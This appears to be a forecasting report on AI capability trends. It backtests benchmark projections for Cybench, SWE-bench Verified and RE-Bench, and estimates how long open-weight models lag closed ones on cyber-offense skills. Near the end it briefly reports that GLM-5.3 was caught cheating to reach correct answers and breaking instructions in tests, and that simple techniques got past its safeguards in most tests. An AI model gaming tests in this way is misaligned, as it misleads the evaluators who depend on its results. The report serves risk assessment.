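TakeOverBench lists scores from the official leaderboard of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The record score rose from 8% in February 2024 to 10%, 13% and 18% by June, then to 23% in January 2025, 38% in May and 55% in September. The table shows what a logistic curve capped at 100% would have predicted from the records available at three cut-off dates. The first is August 2024, when the Cybench paper came out.

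| Cut-off | Forecast for | Record stands | Logistic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | January 2025 | 18% | 47% | 23% |
| August 2024 | May 2025 | 18% | 65% | 38% |
| August 2024 | September 2025 | 18% | 82% | 55% |
| January 2025 | May 2025 | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| January 2025 | September 2025 | 23% | 42% | 55% |
| May 2025 | September 2025 | 38% | 47% | 55% |

Over all six forecasts, the logistic has an RMSE of 20 points and the baseline 24, so the curve is barely worth fitting. The small difference is due to the first cut-off, whose four records span only four months and happened to rise quickly. From the later cut-offs, the logistic's RMSE is 9 points and the baseline's is 23.

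The predictions also went from far too high to somewhat too low. A forecaster who had run only the first test would have learned to expect slower progress than the curve predicted, just before progress sped up.

### Leaks that flatter a method

A leak is information from after the cut-off that gets into the forecast. Ability scores are a common source of leaks. Item response theory estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so a benchmark published in 2025 can change the estimated ability of a 2023 model. Elo ratings have the same problem, because users keep voting on old models. The forecaster therefore has to re-estimate these scores at every cut-off.

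The choice of benchmarks can also leak hindsight into a backtest. People usually backtest on tests that are popular today, and those tests are popular because scores on them moved. This leaves out tests where scores stayed near zero or that models saturated within weeks, which are the cases where an S-curve does worst.

Leaks from misdated model versions are easier to overlook. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasting data include the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but date it March 2022. A backtest with a 2023 cut-off would therefore include a score for a model that did not yet exist. The Cybench example may have a similar leak, since the leaderboard gives release dates and someone may have tested a model months after its release.

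If a forecaster tries several methods and reports the error of the best one, the choice of method leaks information from the test data. Some of that method's advantage is luck. The forecaster can get a fairer estimate of its error by holding back a final period of data until after choosing the method.

The scores used to check a forecast can also change after publication. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its Cybench grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong. The corrected chart shows Claude Opus 4.5 at 89%, up from the 82% Anthropic published in November 2025. The set of challenges also shrank from 39 to 35, which may explain part of the change. A forecast should therefore name the source and version of the score that will settle it.

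### Six methods on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most systematic published backtest of these methods. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results, and tried to predict scores on six benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, science questions and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

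The six methods forecast benchmark scores from either release date or scaled training compute. Two predict the score directly with an S-curve, and the other four first predict Elo or PC-1, the first principal component, and then use it to predict the score. The table gives each method's RMSE on record-setting models.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
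| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date with PC-1 did best. The researchers guarded against one leak by recalculating the principal component at each cut-off and leaving out the benchmark they were predicting. Their data table has only one Elo rating per model, so the Elo results probably benefited from votes cast after the cut-off.

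Using Elo instead of a direct fit reduced the error by a quarter for release date but increased it by two-thirds for compute. There is no obvious reason for this difference. Pimpale and colleagues warn that frontier errors are noisy because so few models set records. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, for example, no model beat the record that a DeepSeek model set in January 2024.

In a separate test, they predicted benchmark scores for all models, not just record-setters, from each measure's actual value. The RMSE was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date does badly because developers release weak models all the time. Because this test covers more models, it gives firmer evidence that a general ability measure predicts benchmark scores better than date or compute does. But it leaves out the harder step of forecasting the ability of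 future models.

An error of 0.082 is sizable. The record on MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, rose from 41% to 56% in under 11 months, so 8 percentage points was nearly six months of progress at that rate.

Pimpale and colleagues did not report a no-change baseline, but their appendix contains the scores needed to estimate one. Predicting that each new record will equal the best score before its test window gives an RMSE of roughly 0.06 to 0.11, depending on how one averages the errors and treats ties. The best of the six methods has an RMSE in the middle of that range. The backtest therefore helps rank the methods but provides no clear evidence that any of them predicts better than assuming no progress.

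Forecasts that assumed no progress had small errors, mainly because the test windows were so short. The three test groups together cover about nine months of 2024, and some windows lasted only two months. Records on most of the benchmarks rose by just a few points in that time. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

The data have other weaknesses. All 38 models are open-weight, so "frontier" means the best of that group, and none is a reasoning model. Some scores are almost certainly wrong, such as Qwen2.5-72B's 1% on hard mathematics problems, on which its predecessor got 38%. The frontier rule removes such scores from the test, but they still affect the curve that converts ability into scores, which the researchers fitted to all the models.

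### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the method based on release date and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

We can compare these forecasts with human ones. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. The Pimpale forecasts in the table assume the best available agent software, except on RE-Bench, where the researchers only had scores from light elicitation.

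| Test | Best score at start of 2025 | Pimpale forecast | Median person | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and far too low on RE-Bench. It beat the no-change baseline on all three, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. People made almost the same errors on the first two tests and were nearly exact on the third. (The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.)

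Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach a high score on each test.

| Milestone | Central forecast | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By end of 2025 |

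Two of the three dates fall inside their intervals. Even if the intervals had true 95% coverage, at least one of the three dates would fall outside 14% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about coverage. The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide, so the date was likely to fall inside it.

The forecast for **SWE-bench Verified** looks like a success, but scores first fell behind it and then moved ahead. The forecast curve rose from 87% in January to 90% in March, so a score of 81% at the end of 2025 was three or four months behind. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only 80.8% in February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, which put it about three or four months ahead of the curve.

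The test had also become less trustworthy by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says contamination is increasing and recommends a different test. Some of the rise to 93.9% may therefore have come from models memorizing the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test as flawed and says Epoch AI significantly upgraded its agent software in February 2026. Anyone who scored the forecast with Epoch AI's results would have to separate the effect of that upgrade from improvements in the models.

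The forecast for simple agent software was much less accurate. It was 54% for January 2026, but Willison reports a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% using only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had projected a gap of 33 points between simple and highly developed agent software, and the actual gap was about four points. Newer models seem to have relied much less on agent software. They also reasoned at length before acting, which the forecast did not account for.

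**Cybench** is the only one of the three that tests a dangerous skill, and its 90% milestone came ten months early. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges. The exact date is debatable because the model's score on the full set would be 86% if it failed the three that Anthropic skipped. But the forecast was clearly too late, since the corrected grading puts Opus 4.5 at 89% in November 2025.

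The choice of source also affects how accurate the forecasts appear. The highest score in TakeOverBench's copy of the official leaderboard is 55%, from September 2025. A forecaster who relied on that copy in January 2026 would have concluded that the 55% forecast for simple agent software was exactly right and that the forecast for the best software was too high.

Epoch AI looked at why people underestimated scores on Cybench. Some thought the test was hard and had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. Forecasts of published scores on dangerous capability tests include a guess about what developers will disclose.

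### Averages, single tasks and a new kind of model

Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding by Owen (2024) that helps explain why some tests are harder to forecast. Owen modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, as a function of scaled training compute. The average score over many tasks was predictable, but scores on individual tasks were not.

Averaging cancels errors that differ from task to task. If forecasts for single tasks typically miss by 20 points and their errors are independent, a forecast for the average of 25 tasks will typically miss by about 4. Shared errors do not cancel, so averaging helps less when the tasks are similar. A policy that depends on one simulated network or one kind of exploit therefore needs a wider forecast interval than a policy that depends on a broad index.

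Forecasting is also especially difficult while scores are low, before the steep part of the S-curve, as Ho and colleagues note, citing Owen. Cybench was at that stage in early 2025, when the best model that Pimpale and colleagues had run on it with their own software solved only 20% of the challenges.

Ho and colleagues ran a backtest on their general ability scale by extending the frontier trend from a cut-off in autumn 2024 (they give both September and October) and comparing it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a cut-off at the arrival of reasoning models, which set every later record in their data, and called this choice "maximally pessimistic".

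The result is fairly encouraging for general indices, since the forecast stayed reasonably accurate through a major change in how developers train models. But it comes from a single cut-off, and the size of the error depends on how the forecaster draws the earlier trend. Extending only the slower growth from before April 2024 would have given a forecast 0.34 units too low after a year, or about six months behind. A strict backtest would also re-estimate every ability score using only the benchmarks available at the cut-off.

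Ho and colleagues used simulated data, where they knew the true trend, to test whether a forecaster could have noticed the change in time. Their detector usually found a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. An alarm from such a detector is enough reason to look for other evidence, but not to replace the forecast.

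### Revising a forecast after seven weeks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used METR's time-horizon trend to forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, she responded to a single surprising result, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, by calling her software forecasts much too conservative and raising her guess to more than 100 hours.

She had good reasons to revise her forecast. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after the model she had based it on, and ten months of progress were still to come. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. But she acknowledged that METR's estimate was very noisy.

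The January median was 0.7 doublings below the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer tasks, and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings above it. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, those errors are about three and five months. A later model may do better, which would change both errors.

Cotra was right in March about the direction of her error but probably overestimated its size. She is an unusually good forecaster, having placed third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Scoring a forecast on a date fixed in advance, rather than after the first surprise, makes this kind of overcorrection easier to see.

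### Direction of error and useful range

Most of these forecasts were too low. The exceptions are SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, the first Cybench cut-off and Cotra's revised guess. Most of the underestimates come from trends that began before reasoning models appeared and ended afterwards, so they are closer to one surprise that affected several tests than to several independent failures.

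A forecaster therefore shouldn't add a standard correction to every projection. A trend fitted to scores since late 2024 already includes the faster growth, so shortening its projections would count the speed-up twice. It is safer to keep the central date and make the interval longer on the early side than on the late side. Pimpale and colleagues' intervals were instead longer on the late side, as tends to happen with S-curves whose slopes are uncertain.

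How far ahead the forecasts are useful also depends on how fast scores on the test are changing. Over two to four months, the 2024 backtest doesn't show that the best methods beat an assumption of no change. Over four to eight months, forecasts from the later Cybench cut-offs miss by 6 to 13 points, compared with 15 to 32 for the baseline. At 10 to 12 months, the trends were still broadly right, but errors equal to six months of progress were common.

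The evidence on forecasts more than a year ahead is poor and discouraging. The February 2025 forecast put the 90% milestone on Cybench and the expert level on RE-Bench both about 22 months away, but models reached them in about 12 and 10 months, respectively. A developer who needs a year to prepare safeguards should treat a central forecast of two years as a reason to start now.

Dangerous capability tests are harder to backtest than general benchmarks because their records are shorter. Cybench came out in August 2024, and Anthropic declared it saturated 18 months later, in February 2026. If a forecaster needs six months of scores to fit a curve and wants to predict a year ahead, that record allows only one backtest. A general index starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 allowed three by late 2026. Epoch AI's cyber trend line was based on little more than a year of data when Claude Mythos Preview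 exceeded it.

One way around this is to backtest the method on general benchmarks and treat the errors as the minimum to expect on the dangerous test, because that test usually has fewer tasks, more changes in elicitation and more refusals, all of which add error. For biology, where laboratory results come from occasional human trials, there may be no series of scores to backtest on.

Forecasting a policy decision is even harder. The AI Digest survey also asked whether three of OpenAI's official risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI judged that all three rose. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These answers scored 0.26, slightly worse than the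 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the same people had predicted most of the benchmark scores well. Their largest error was on biological and chemical help for non-experts, which many of them thought models could not yet provide. Nobody could score the survey's fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

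## Projecting when open-weight models catch up

The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, meaning people can use them only through their developers. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore want to know how long they have after a dangerous closed model is released before an open-weight model matches it.

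The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. It differs from the gap in score on a given day. When Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best closed model scored 157.7. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.8, but Kimi K2.6 was only three days further behind.

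### Measuring the lag

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Score closed and open-weight models on the same tests under the same conditions.
2. List the record scores of each group by date, dating each open-weight model from the day its weights became available.
3. For each score that both groups have reached, subtract the closed model's date from the open-weight model's date.
4. List the closed models' scores that no open-weight model has matched, with the time that has passed since each one.

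The forecaster also has to decide what counts as catching up. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. This gave an average lag of four months on the ECI for January to May 2026. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher raised the lag to six months.

The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is much closer to the stricter estimate.

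The way of counting time can matter even more. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score. By that method, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In May 2026, Epoch AI instead measured, for each day, how long ago a closed model had first beaten the score of that day's best open-weight model. By that method, DeepSeek-V2 would have been at most about two months behind on its release, because no closed model beat GPT-4 until March 2024.

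The day-by-day method also counts the wait between open-weight releases. If each new open-weight record is five months behind when it is released, and a new one arrives every three months, the average lag is six and a half months.

Open-weight models can fall further behind in skill even if their lag in months stays constant. If time horizons double every D months, a lag of L months makes the closed model's horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as the open-weight model's. With a six-month lag, the closed model's horizon is 1.7 times as long if horizons double every 8 months (AISI's cyber estimate from November 2025) and 3.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months (the late-2026 figure for METR's software tasks).

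### Why the published estimates differ

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different cyber tests and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. In October, Barry published Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

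| Estimate | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
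| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the cyber lag's apparent return to growth after July, in the last row, comes from a change in the end date used to measure it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, less than six months after GPT-5.4 and less than five after Mythos Preview. A lag of six to seven months fits these dates only if it is measured to October, whereas AISI's July estimates are measured from release to release.

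The lag also depends on the kind of task. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the 32-step company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but both open-weight models lagged further on long attacks, which are closer to what a real attacker has to do.

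AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. That conclusion depends on only two recent models, and AISI hasn't published the detailed results behind the 2025 range. The matches on narrow tasks are fairly robust, since they didn't change when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind on cyber than on general ability. CAISI found a longer lag on general ability, while Epoch AI's headline figures show a longer one on cyber. Under strict matching, Epoch AI's two lags are nearly equal.

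### Biases in the estimates

**Unmatched jumps** aren't counted in an average of completed catch-up times. Suppose open-weight models matched three closed models after 4, 5 and 6 months and have not matched a fourth after 9. The completed lags average five months. Counting the fourth as nine months raises the average to six, which is a minimum because the fourth lag hasn't ended. AISI warns that its July result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

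**Unreleased closed models** make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company finishes a model three months before anyone outside can test it, the lag in actual capability is three months longer than the lag in published scores. Defenders who get access only at release don't benefit from those extra months.

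**Weaker elicitation** has the opposite effect. AISI did not optimize its set-up for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The prompt format can also matter. CAISI used one that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out differences in price. A 100-million-token run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs could help with tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with tasks where it gets stuck at the same step every time.

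**Tuning to public benchmarks** can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI says they tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. CAISI's results partly support this. GLM-5.2 was 0.3 logits behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and 1.6 logits behind on PortBench, a private one. But it was about 0.8 logits behind Claude Opus 4.8 on both. The two benchmarks also test different programming skills, so tuning may not explain why the gap with GPT-5.5 was larger on PortBench.

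### Have open-weight models matched the April jumps?

By late October 2026, GLM-5.3's Cyber-ECI score of 160 was close to GPT-5.5's 162 and somewhat behind Mythos Preview's 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was also more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In July, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Twice GLM-5.2's score would be close to GPT-5.5's, although the Japanese institute may have used different tests.

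GLM-5.3 can also exploit widely used software. Epoch AI gave it Firefox security patches that hadn't yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model identified the flaws from the patches and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

Long attacks remain harder for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular also caught the model breaking instructions in separate tests, so testers should check how it reached its answers before counting them as successes.

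GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits but has not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. This evidence supports a narrower claim than those made so far. Fasano and colleagues say that models with Mythos Preview's exploit-building skills "have now arrived", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". The best closed models have also improved, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scoring 171 on the index.

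### What could change the lag

The lag stays constant only if open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did when they were at the same level. If they improve at r times that speed, the lag grows by 1 − r months each month. Over a year, a six-month lag would grow to nine months at 0.75 times the speed and shrink to three months at 1.25 times the speed.

**Distillation**, training one model on a stronger model's outputs, could let open-weight developers catch up faster. But it requires access to closed models, so tighter restrictions on that access could lengthen the lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's skills as an agent rival those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Similar skills alone don't show that distillation took place, because a developer could also reach that level through its own training.

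Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, improved partly by practicing cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company ran this training in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the improvement came from post-training, without a new underlying model. Blocking distillation would not stop a developer from training a model this way.

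**Chip controls** could slow the developers of leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those figures are based on where the chips are, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Controls on overseas data centers would restrict those rentals.

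The effect on the lag could be slow to appear. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek V4-Pro used about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is a speculative estimate. V4-Pro was still only five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks. Developers can also keep improving existing models with post-training, as Z.ai did. But post-training and testing need chips too, so a shortage that lasts for several model generations would probably lengthen the lag. The lag estimates to October 2026 are too early to show the effect of controls on overseas data centers.

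**Withholding weights** has a more direct effect, but its size depends on how many developers do it. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. It added only half a month to the lag. Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. (They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.)

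Meta's move away from releasing weights had a larger effect on the lag. In 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without the weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, a score that closed models had passed only two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that month, was at least five months behind closed models by the same measure, so Meta's decision added about three months to the lag.

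Withholding a model's weights matters less when other developers are close behind. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service in the spring of 2026, but Kimi K2.6 beat its ECI score within three weeks.

### A projection for GPT-6 Astra

A forecaster can count an open-weight model as matching GPT-6 Astra on cyber when its Cyber-ECI score is at least as high as Astra's in the same version of the index. Astra came out in September 2026 and scores 171. The simplest way to project when a match will happen is to add past lags to Astra's release date. Another is to start from GLM-5.3's score of 160 in late August and assume that open-weight models will gain points as fast as closed models recently did.

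The closed frontier rose from 157 with GPT-5.4 in March to 171 with Astra, or about 2.2 points a month. That period includes the April jump, and starting from Mythos Preview's 165 instead gives about 1.1 points a month.

| Assumption | Projected match with Astra |
|---|---|
| Lag of 4 months, as on narrow tasks | January 2027 |
| Lag of 7 months, as on simulated networks | April 2027 |
| Lag of 10 months, the top of AISI's 2025 range | July 2027 |
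| Open-weight models gain 2.2 points a month | Late January 2027 |
| Open-weight models gain 1.1 points a month | June 2027 |

A reasonable forecast is that open-weight models will catch up in April 2027, with a range from January to July. The four-month lag looks too short because no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on the index by 23 October 2026, six and a half months after Anthropic announced it. For Mythos Preview, a lag of 4 to 10 months means a match between August 2026 and February 2027, so the delay doesn't yet contradict the method.

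A looser definition of catching up would give earlier dates. If a score within three points of Astra's counted as a match, open-weight models would need only 8 more points, and the two growth rates would give mid-December 2026 and early April 2027. If open-weight models also had to break into Zero Energy, AISI's well-defended network, as reliably as Astra did, the date would probably be later, because they lag further on long attacks.

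The range assumes that at least one leading developer keeps publishing weights. If every developer capable of matching Astra withheld its weights, the date could be much later than July. The forecaster should give that possibility its own probability, since the past lags include no such case.

### Why the cyber lag does not carry over to biology

AISI says that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. A computer can check an exploit much more easily than advice on growing a virus, so the post-training that helped GLM-5.3 may do much less for biology, and the lag there could be longer.

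The lag in biology could also be shorter, because much of biology is published knowledge that every developer can include in training data. On FrontierScience, a test of written science problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 74.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5%, a difference within the margin of error. But that test covers physics and chemistry as well as biology, and it doesn't measure laboratory troubleshooting or the ability to help someone produce a virus.

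CAISI's biology safeguard test graded whether models complied with sensitive questions and how much detail they gave, not whether their answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models and gave more detail, but this is no substitute for a measure of skill, because a closed model that refuses may have more biology knowledge than an open-weight model that answers.

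To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, testers would have to run the same troubleshooting tests on successive models of both kinds, preferably with refusals removed. The estimate would apply only to written answers. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from the leading closed models of the time, so an open-weight model could match their written scores without making laboratory work much easier for novices.
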